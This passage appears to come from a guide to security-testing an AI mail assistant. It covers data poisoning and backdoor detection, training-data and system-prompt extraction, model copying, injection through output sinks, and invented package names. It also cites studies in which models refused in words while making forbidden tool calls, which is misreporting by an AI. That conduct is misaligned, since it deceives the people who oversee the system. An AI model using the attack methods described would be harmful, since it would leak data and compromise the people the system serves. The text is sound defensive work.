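The mail assistant's company has several thousand fine-tuning examples. An outsider would find it harder than it sounds to poison 50 to 90 of them, because each example pairs an email with a reply written by staff. The outsider would have to send emails that reliably get the desired reply from honest employees. Vassilev and colleagues call the equivalent attack on classifiers "clean-label" poisoning and say it typically takes more examples. A dishonest employee could write both the email and the reply.

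### Checks on data and files

The easiest test is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The publisher of a dataset or model posts the hash, and the person who downloads the file recalculates it and checks that the two match. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this for training sets that consist of web links, because a mismatch reveals that a page has changed since the publisher collected it. To test this check, the tester can alter one character in a copy of the file and see whether the training software rejects it. A matching hash only shows that the file is the one used to calculate the posted hash. The hashes will still match if the publisher's own copy was poisoned or if an attacker replaced both the file and the posted hash.

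For data without a publisher, the tester has to rely on provenance records, which show where each example came from and who changed it. The mail assistant's tester could draw 100 fine-tuning examples at random and trace each one to the original message on the mail server, then sort the whole set by sender and examine any outsider with an unusual number of messages. This can miss an attacker who uses many addresses or has taken over a trusted supplier's account.

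A downloaded model needs another check before anyone opens it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from ordinary malicious code in the model's files, which can run as soon as a computer loads them. The tester should scan the files on an isolated machine for code that resembles known malware, then load the model there and watch for programs that start or connections that open, which can reveal malicious code if it acts during the test. Neither step can detect poisoned weights, because a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers, like the rest of the weights.

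Outlier detection searches the training data for poisoned examples. The tester converts every example into a list of numbers that represents its content, groups similar examples, and reads the small groups that lie far from the rest. This assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones and are numerous enough to form a group. Vassilev and colleagues write that the method works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

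The 250-document result makes this method hard to use in pre-training. If a training set has 200 million documents and a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, someone has to read through about 200,000 false alarms to find 250 poisoned documents. For the company's few thousand emails, the same filter would wrongly flag only a handful of clean messages, which one person could check in an hour.

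### Poisoning a copy on purpose

A developer can find out how vulnerable its training process is by attacking a copy of it. Souly and colleagues' experiments are a good pattern to follow. For the mail assistant, the steps would be as follows.

1. The tester invents a trigger of two or three made-up words and a harmless behaviour, such as ending the draft with an odd sign-off.
2. The tester makes five copies of the fine-tuning set and adds 0, 25, 50, 100 and 250 poisoned examples to them.
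3. Each copy goes through the normal cleaning and review, and the tester counts how many planted examples survive.
4. The company fine-tunes a separate model on each copy, with the same settings as in production.
5. The tester measures how often the sign-off appears after the trigger, after a similar-looking phrase, and in ordinary drafts.
6. The company deletes the poisoned models.

If 25 examples get through the review and create a working backdoor, the review isn't good enough. The copy with no poison shows how often the sign-off appears without poisoning. The similar-looking phrase shows how precise the backdoor is, which affects a tester's chance of finding it by accident. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, it sometimes reacted to the wrong phrase at first, but further training on clean data largely stopped this. An attacker who poisons the data early may therefore have a backdoor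 that is harder to find.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends heavily on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate (how far each example shifts the weights) for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number ranged from 20 to 90. A cheap imitation of the training process with different settings could therefore misjudge the number by a factor of four. The test also assumes that a real attacker's backdoor would resemble the planted one. A process that catches odd sign-offs may still miss examples that make the assistant slightly too generous to one supplier.

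Before step 6, testers can also use the poisoned models to check their backdoor detector. If it misses a backdoor they planted themselves, it isn't worth running on a model from an unknown source.

A related method plants a new backdoor in the suspect model to test whether it already had one. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that, at the start of training, a backdoored model makes smaller errors on the new poisoned examples than a clean model does. The method requires a trustworthy clean model for reference, and the published comparison used a model with only about a billion parameters.

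### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner designed to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. The researchers found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more accurately than they repeat clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens so that the outputs vary. It then groups the outputs by similarity and picks out strings that recur within the largest group. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts.

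The scanner scores each candidate trigger on three measurements. The first is how strongly the tokens of the user's prompt attend to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others, and the prompt's tokens attend only weakly to a real trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The second is whether the model's output becomes much more predictable. The third is how far the output differs from the normal reply to the same prompt. The scanner ranks the candidates, and the tester can confirm the highest-ranked ones by trying them.

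This method requires access to the weights but no further training, and the tester doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. It assumes that the model leaks the trigger and that the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. The test used a simpler procedure than the scanner's 510 settings, so it doesn't prove that the full scanner would fail, but the texts contained very little for a scanner to find.

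Many other backdoors have no fixed trigger string. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger. A customer could download such a model, test it thoroughly, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it on company emails, so the customer needs to repeat the tests on the tuned model. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

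### Inspecting weights and activations

A tester who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can subtract the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's and examine the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly this difference acts on every token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning of the same original amplifies much the same tokens, so most of the initial signal is unrelated to a backdoor. Khilar therefore fine-tunes the original several times on clean data and looks for the token that stands out compared with those runs. The method ranked a trigger token first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect model.

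Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows the measurement can defeat the method by adding a penalty for that measurement during training. The backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change, but the method no longer identified the trigger. The models were tiny by current standards, the task was artificial, and Khilar is an independent researcher working alone. Khilar also quotes the final report of TrojAI, a U.S. government research programme on tampered models, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

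Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only add training examples, and a backdoor that a model has to learn from examples may be easier to find. So a tester has more reason to trust a clean result on a model the company fine-tuned itself than on one from an unknown uploader.

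Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. The tester records them for prompts that should and shouldn't lead to bad behaviour, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that separated backdoored behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, some without any examples of the trigger. But the researchers had made the backdoored models themselves and could trigger the backdoors to check the results. On an unknown model, a probe has nothing to detect until a triggered input arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for clearing one before deployment.

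A successful probe also doesn't show which part of the model produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the switch. A developer who removes the features a probe relies on should therefore test the backdoor again before assuming it is gone.

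Some monitors compare the model with a second one while both are running. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the main model suddenly rejects most proposals, a backdoor may be active. The method assumes the draft model is clean, because two models with the same backdoor would produce the same bad reply. Harmless short answers cause most false alarms.

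### False alarms

The published results use different units, so their false positive rates aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's detection test, first version | Weights, the original model and several clean fine-tunes | All the backdoored models | 2 of 6 clean models |
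| Khilar's detection test, with rescaled differences | The same | All the backdoored models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Feeding replies back as prompts | Ordinary prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models (0.17%) |
| Repeating the same prompt | Ordinary prompts | A trigger in 0.83% of rounds | 0 of 1,200 rounds on clean models |

The scanner's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* and cover models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of clearing all 13.

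Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when few models have backdoors. Suppose one in every thousand models in a public collection has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false. A scanner that names a candidate trigger is more useful here than one that only labels a model "suspicious", because the tester can enter the trigger and see how the model responds.

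Test conditions can also make a detector look better than it is. *ConfGuard* (2025), which looks for long runs of tokens that the model generated with unusual confidence, poisoned 10% of the training examples in its main experiment. It also counts an input as an attack only when the reply contains the attacker's complete target text, so an attack that produces half of that text doesn't count as a miss.

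### Behaviour before and after fine-tuning

The mail assistant's company should compare its tuned model's refusals, tool calls and drafts with those of the provider's original. The prompts should include the fixed attacks from the tests of user prompts, ordinary requests, and the names, product codes and phrases that appear most often in the fine-tuning emails. If mentioning one supplier changes the terms the tuned model accepts, someone should read every fine-tuning example that mentions that supplier.

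A difference from the original model doesn't by itself prove poisoning, because fine-tuning on clean data changes a model too. Souly and colleagues ran 100 questions from each of several standard tests on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a set of easy science questions, the original scored 95%, a version fine-tuned on clean data 50%, and a poisoned version 75%. Refusals of harmless but alarming-looking questions rose from 6% to 29% with clean data and 39% with poisoned data. Anyone who compared only the science scores would have mistaken the clean model for the poisoned one. A better comparison includes a third model, fine-tuned on examples that the company has checked by hand.

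The test also works only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. The poisoned version above would have scored perfectly on a standard refusal test because it refused every harmful request that lacked its trigger, yet it complied with 96% of those that included it.

Comparing refusals works much better when someone has removed the safeguards openly. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention, and anyone who can start a fine-tuning job may be able to do it. The company should first test access. The tester uses an ordinary employee's account to try to start a job, read the training files and connect the assistant to a different tuned model, and all three attempts should fail.

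The tester next checks which training data the provider's service accepts. With the provider's permission, the tester submits one training set of ordinary replies, one in which a few replies break a company rule, and one in which they all do. The tester notes which sets the service rejects and runs the refusal tests on every model the service produces. The test includes ordinary replies because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper whose title says that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". If refusals fall after a harmless update, the company needs to add examples of proper refusals and repeat the comparison.

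Access checks don't help when a model's weights are openly available, because anyone can fine-tune a private copy. The developer can still measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the safeguards, by training copies on increasing numbers of harmful examples until they stop refusing harmful requests. If 50 examples are enough, the developer should assume before release that versions without safeguards will exist.

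## Testing what outputs leak and what they do to other software

The mail assistant can leak text from its fine-tuning emails even if nobody poisoned them. An employee who asks for a reply to one customer might get a draft that quotes another customer's discount. An output can also do damage without revealing anything, for example if the assistant writes web code into an answer and the browser runs it.

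Leaks and unsafe output sinks need different tests. To find a leak, the tester has to know the secret and look for it in the output. To find an unsafe sink, the tester needs access to the program that receives the output and watches what it does, and the text itself can be meaningless. Extraction prompts can't show that a browser runs code from the output, and confirming that it runs none doesn't rule out a leak, such as someone's salary appearing on the page.

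### Getting training text back out

Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from that data and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. This works on a model that simply continues text, but an assistant tends to answer the prompt instead, so it can pass the test even though it has memorised the passage.

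In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to four commercial assistants in August and September 2025, using only query access. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply contained at least 60% of the expected words in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model announced the end of the book or the query budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent them randomly misspelt and reshuffled versions of the request until one worked. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

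| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models. The team also chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised, and even so, most of its experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. But the successes are hard to dispute, because the team counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, and none of the four models could continue a control novel published after their training had ended.

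A refusal is poor evidence that the text isn't in the model. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes granted requests it had refused earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to give long replies but complied when the team asked for short ones.

Fine-tuning can also undo the training that stops a model from reproducing memorised text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on summaries of books outside the fine-tuning set. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels had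 a similar effect, but machine-written stories had little, which suggests that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text memorised during the original training.

These percentages can't be compared with those of Ahmed and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues count any match of five words or more across 100 attempts per excerpt. In their tests across authors, 77% of the matched words came from runs of only five to nine words. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words, which can't be coincidence. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't measure the leading models of late 2026.

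The mail assistant's company fine-tunes its model, so it has to test the tuned version. The tester could pick 100 fine-tuning emails that each contain a detail nobody could guess, such as an order number. The tester would then give the assistant the text just before that detail and repeat each request 20 times. Another 100 emails from the same months, kept out of the fine-tuning set, serve as a control. The assistant will reproduce payment terms and polite closings from both groups, but it should not produce correct order numbers from either. The test account must have no access to the original emails, or the assistant may look up the answer in the inbox.

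### Canaries and exposure

Real emails are hard to test with because the tester can't control how often a detail appears in them or how easy it is to guess. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) solved this with a four-step procedure that involves planting canaries before training.

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill in the digits at random.
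2. Add several such canaries to a copy of the training data, some once and others ten or a hundred times.
3. Train a test model on that copy with exactly the settings planned for the real one.
4. Measure how likely the model considers each canary compared with the other numbers that could have filled the same format.

For the last step, the tester ranks all the possible secrets by likelihood, with the likeliest at rank 1. The exposure of the canary is then

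exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, and an attacker who guesses in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses, while random guessing takes about 500 million on average. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, its rank is random and the median exposure is 1 bit.

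Exposure depends on the number of possible secrets, so values for different formats can't be compared directly. The maximum for a four-digit PIN is 13.3 bits. A PIN that the model ranks first therefore has a lower exposure than a nine-digit number at rank 1,000, even though an attacker would get the PIN on the first guess.

In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the model ranked the planted number, or canary, 281265017 as the most likely of a billion candidates. But 0 was the most likely first digit, so asking for the number and taking the most likely digit each time would not have revealed the canary. Exposure can detect memorisation that never shows up in the replies. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same measure to fine-tuning. It also compares the result with a model fine-tuned without canaries, to check whether planting them changed ordinary performance.

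Scoring a billion alternatives takes a lot of computing, so testers usually score a random sample. If a canary beats all of 10,000 sampled alternatives, its exposure is probably above about 13 bits, but the sample can't show how far above. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled scores.

They also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google had trained it on millions of users' messages, so a memorised phrase from one person's mail could have appeared as a suggestion in another's. The canaries were phrases of random words. The model showed no sign of memorising canaries that were planted very rarely. A canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of possible phrases but is far too low for extraction. But the training set held billions of word sequences,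 and a training set of a few thousand emails would dilute a canary much less.

The main obstacle for the mail assistant's company is that calculating exposure requires the model's likelihoods, which the provider's interface may not return. In that case the company can ask the provider to run the test, or it can fine-tune an open model on the same emails to get a rough estimate. The estimate would be rough because, as Carlini and colleagues found, models with similar accuracy could memorise very different amounts depending on their training settings.

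### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a model's training data included a particular text, without necessarily getting the model to repeat it. For example, a former customer might want to know whether a company trained its model on her complaint. The tester typically measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which usually requires access to token probabilities, and concludes that the text was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. To measure how often this conclusion is right, the tester also needs texts known to be in the training data and others known to be absent from it.

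Non-members, texts known to be absent from a model's training data, are hard to find. Researchers have often used texts written after training ended, but these differ from the members in date and topic, so a test can separate old text from new without detecting whether the model trained on either. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference attacks, demonstrated the problem with a program that looks only at which words a text contains and doesn't use the language model. The program found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets examined. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) ran a common membership test on two sets of Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on, one held back from training and one written after 2023, and the test still told them apart.

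*A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) reports that attacks generally score better the more the texts in the training data differ from the texts outside it. The best threshold also changes with the size of the model and the type of text, so a threshold tuned on news articles may be wrong for emails.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that attacks may perform poorly without these differences because a large model often sees each text only once among a huge number of others, which leaves little trace. It also points out that members and non-members share many phrases. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the distinction itself has blurred. Training sets cover much of the internet, where the same passage can appear in many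 places, so a text that the developer left out may have a near-copy in the training set.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) concludes that, however good a test is, nobody can know how often it wrongly identifies data as training data without a proper sample of non-members, meaning data the model was not trained on. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tries to supply such a sample for the OLMo 2 models by matching members and non-members on quality, date and wording. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can check how much of a test's score comes from the mismatch.

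The mail assistant's company can avoid most of this difficulty because it controls its fine-tuning set. Before fine-tuning, it can remove duplicates and set aside a random fifth of the emails, keeping whole conversations together. The emails used for fine-tuning and those set aside then differ only by chance. This doesn't help with the provider's original training data. The company should be sceptical of anyone who claims to have proved what is in that data from likelihoods alone.

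### Recovering the system prompt

A tester needs only an ordinary account to try to extract a system prompt. The tester first asks for the prompt directly, then asks the model to translate or continue it, and also tries asking for a little more with each message. Because the company wrote the prompt, it can compare the answers with the original, which an outside attacker can't do.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses among 28 such techniques according to what has worked so far, and reports success against all 41 commercial models tested. But the team counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, and a model can repeat the same mistake. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. By the team's classification, 68% of the extractions recovered only a basic identity and generic guidelines, and 2% were verbatim. The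 evidence is stronger where the true prompt is available. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.89 with the prompt xAI had published, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The same team also tested defences by planting known prompts in four models. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt lowered the average similarity only from 0.72 to 0.68, and slightly raised it for Claude Opus 4.5. Describing the attack techniques in the prompt lowered the average to 0.59. A filter outside the model can catch blunt requests, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that scoring one message at a time has limits against an attacker who adapts over several turns.

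Similarity scores can be a very poor measure of what an attacker has learned. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from the mail assistant. The real prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. On a common measure of word overlap, an extracted version that tells the agent to *refuse* to do these things scored 84 out of 100, while a version with the right meaning in different words scored 27. It's better to list ten facts in the prompt that an attacker could use, such as the amount above which the assistant must ask a manager, and count how many the tester recovers.

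A failed attempt to extract a prompt is weaker evidence of security in an agent than in a simple chatbot. Li and colleagues found that a basic extraction attack did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when the software showed only the final answer. Their own attack, which rebuilds the prompt section by section, recovered more from the same kinds of system.

They also measure how much the extracted prompt raises the success rate of a later attack. The company can run a simpler version of this test by giving the real prompt to one tester and nothing to another, and having both write malicious emails. If both testers' emails succeed equally often, keeping the prompt secret adds little protection. The company should remove any password from the prompt whatever the test shows.

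### Copying the model

Model extraction means copying a model through its interface. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's behaviour from recovering its internal parts. To copy the behaviour, an attacker collects the model's replies and trains another model on them. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that this requires only standard fine-tuning tools and no knowledge of the original model's architecture.

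With the provider's permission, a tester could collect 5,000 of the mail assistant's replies, fine-tune a small open model on them, and compare the copy with the assistant on 500 new requests. The tester should also run the small model on these requests without the fine-tuning, since it may already write decent emails. Some of the 500 requests should be attacks, because an attacker could practise in private on a copy that matches the assistant even on adversarial inputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes such copies from those that match the original only on ordinary inputs.

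The tester should also check whether anyone noticed the 5,000 requests. Each request looks plausible on its own, so the evidence of copying accumulates across an account's traffic, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues.

Recovering parts of a model usually requires more than chat replies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack on a model's last layer, which turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the list is shorter than the vocabulary, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the layer. The attack relies on the interface's logit bias option, which lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The simplest defence is to remove that option. A provider's tester should check which scores and options the interface exposes. The mail assistant's chat panel exposes none, so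 the provider should run this test.

### Leaks from one user to another

Smart Compose could have leaked one user's text to another through its training data. A running system can also leak text between users through document stores, saved notes and cached answers. Testing for these leaks requires two ordinary accounts and, ideally, the server's logs.

The first account puts a different canary in a chat message, an email, a private document and a saved note. The second account then asks questions that would retrieve each of these items. The tester should search the server's whole response for the canaries, because the panel may hide a passage that the browser has already received.

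The tester should also ask exactly the same question from both accounts, such as "When is my next meeting?" Some systems save money by reusing recent answers from a cache. If the cache looks up answers only by the question's wording, the second employee gets the first one's schedule. The tester should repeat this with many simultaneous requests, since some mix-ups happen only when the system is busy. Testing a single pair of accounts can miss leaks between departments or customers, so the tester should choose pairs with one account on each side of every boundary that matters.

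### Following an output to the next program

To find output sinks, the tester goes back to the system diagram and traces every output to the programs that receive it, including those several steps away. The mail assistant's answers go to the employee's browser and to the log, which security staff probably read in a browser while signed in with more privileges than the employee.

Each sink gets a marker that does something visible and harmless if the program treats it as an instruction.

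| Sink | Marker | Sign of failure | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Web code that would change the page's title | The title changes | Display answers as text, with a short list of permitted formatting |
| Database | A surname with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien | The database reports a malformed command | Parameterised queries |
| Command line | A file name containing a command to create an empty file in a test folder | The empty file appears | Pass the name separately from the command |
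| Code repository | A change to the build instructions that prints a marked line | The line appears before anyone has approved the change | Require approval before the build runs |

The tester first sends the marker straight to the sink, as with the harmless web code described earlier, and then openly asks the assistant to include it in an answer. The second run matters because other software may change the text on the way. Many chat panels convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, into web code, so a string that looks like stray punctuation when it leaves the model can be a working link when it reaches the browser. Each sink needs several markers because a program may neutralise one special character but not another.

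These tests are still needed when a system has a content filter, because such filters usually look for harmful meaning. Suppose the assistant copies a supplier's name from an email and a script pastes it into a database command. A filter for threats or hate speech should let "O'Brien" through, but the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and reports an error. An attacker could use the same flaw for SQL injection, with a "name" that the filter would treat as a typing mistake. The tester should record both the filter's decision and what the receiving software did, because an output can pass the filter and still be executed.

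An image in an answer can leak data without anyone clicking on it. To display the image, the browser requests it from the address given in the answer. If that address belongs to an attacker and ends with a line from a confidential email, the request sends that line to the attacker. The mail assistant's confirmation button doesn't prevent this, because loading an image doesn't send a message.

To test whether an assistant's output can leak data, the company sets up its own web server on an outside address and gets the assistant to include an image from it, with a canary at the end of the image's address. If the canary appears in the server's log, the data got out. An ordinary link normally sends data only when someone clicks it, but some chat programs fetch a preview as soon as someone pastes the link, so the tester should paste the answer into the programs that staff use. If the company allows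 images only from approved sites, the tester should also check whether any of those sites forwards requests elsewhere.

### Invented package names

Coding assistants sometimes invent plausible names for packages, the ready-made pieces of software that developers download from public registries. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malware under it, and anyone who then follows the assistant's suggestion will install the malware.

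Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 replies to Python and JavaScript questions from five models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one may reach several providers' users, although the registries block some of them. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

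The measured rate depends heavily on how the tester counts. Earlier versions of the study gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they used outdated package lists and partly because they counted correct Python code as wrong when a package's import name differed from its registry name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per reply, because it refused or gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions.

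Checking whether a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names were already registered, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. All of these would pass an existence check, so the paper's detector adds a classifier that uses features of the name and its registry record.

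A tester can send the coding assistant 200 requests typical of the company's work, extract every package name, and look each one up without installing anything. If a package exists, the tester also checks its first release date and whether it is the one the code needs. To test the build server, the machine that assembles the company's software, the tester puts an empty package with a made-up name in a private test registry, adds that name to generated code, and sees whether the server installs the package before anyone has approved it.

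## Testing tools and permissions

A tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it, whereas an invented package name does no harm until somebody installs the package. A planted email might get the mail assistant to forward a contract to a stranger, and the assistant might then tell the employee that it can't share contracts outside the company. That reply looks like a pass, so the tester has to score the assistant's calls and their effects, as in the tests with planted emails.

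### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse in words while misusing a tool. In February 2026 they gave six models simulated tools from fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and tried to talk them into forbidden actions such as exporting patient records. A program compared every call with a list of forbidden actions. GPT-5.2 did worst when its system prompt encouraged tool use. In 211 of the 266 runs where its final message was a refusal (79%), it had made a forbidden call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

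Some of those calls may be less serious than they sound. A model might open a record, read it and then decline to discuss it. Declining after the call may be tolerable when the tool only reads files, but not when it sends them, because the files have already been sent.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent five open models matching harmful requests in separate conversations, with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The mail assistant's company therefore can't rely on the provider's chat-only jailbreak results.

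A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading. Command R 7B had the lowest rate in that study, but it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every time it did, the call was unsafe. Similarly, when Cartagena and Teixeira told DeepSeek V3.2 to call tools proactively, it called them less, and its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%. The tester should therefore also report how often the assistant used any tool.

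Testers need to count attempted tool calls separately from completed ones. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but private data appeared in their replies 6 to 31 percentage points less often. A tester who counted only attempts would think the blocking was useless, while one who counted only leaks might think the model itself had become safer and switch the blocking off.

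The scoring rules need testing too. The rules in this study passed 779 small automated tests but still flagged 3.8% of runs in which the user made a legitimate request.

### Checking tools one at a time

Testing an agent's tools takes six steps.

1. List the tools the agent should have and the ones it can actually call.
2. Compare each tool's permissions with what its tasks need.
3. Send each tool malformed, extreme and simultaneous inputs.
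4. Try actions that the user has no right to take.
5. Check that confirmation steps hold back an action until a person agrees.
6. Try harmful sequences of calls that the system allows one by one.

The tester should list the declared tools from the text that the software sends to the model, rather than from the documentation, which may be out of date, or the assistant's own account of what it can do. The tester then checks which functions each tool's software actually accepts. A mail connector installed for reading and sending may also accept commands to delete messages or create forwarding rules.

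For the mail assistant, the comparison of permissions might look like this.

| Tool | What its login allows | What the tasks need |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reading, sending, deleting, creating forwarding rules | Reading and sending |
| Documents | Opening and editing every file the employee can edit | Opening files |
| Calendar | Editing every calendar the employee can edit, inviting anyone | Editing the employee's own calendar, inviting colleagues |

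The ability to create forwarding rules is the most dangerous of these extra permissions, because a single call could set up a rule that copies all future mail to an attacker. To find out whether a permission is unnecessary, the tester removes it from a copy of the system and runs a few hundred ordinary requests. If nothing breaks, the company can remove it from the live system.

Testers should send odd inputs straight to the tool's software, a method called fuzzing, because a model would correct many of them first. The calendar might receive an event on 31 February, an invitation to 10,000 guests, or two bookings of the same room at the same instant. Missing inputs deserve particular attention because some tools treat an empty field as "everything". In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's legitimate tasks, the user wanted DeepSeek to check a single logging setting. It did, then called the tool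 again without naming a setting, which amounted to requesting the whole configuration. A delete function that worked this way could empty a calendar. After each call, the tester should check the calendar itself, since a tool can report an error after making part of the change.

To test the limits of a user's authority, the tester needs two test employees with different rights. The tester sends the same direct calls as each of them and checks whose name the tool's log recorded. If both calls appear under one shared account, the tool can't distinguish an intern from the finance director, and only the model's judgement keeps the intern out of the payroll folder. The tester should also withdraw an employee's access to a folder mid-session and then ask the assistant for a file from it, because some systems check permissions only at the start.

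### Tool descriptions and outside servers

Many assistants also use tools that other companies run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a common way to connect them. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application the user works in, called the host, passes the model's calls to the server. The server supplies each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model chooses tools based on this information, without seeing their code.

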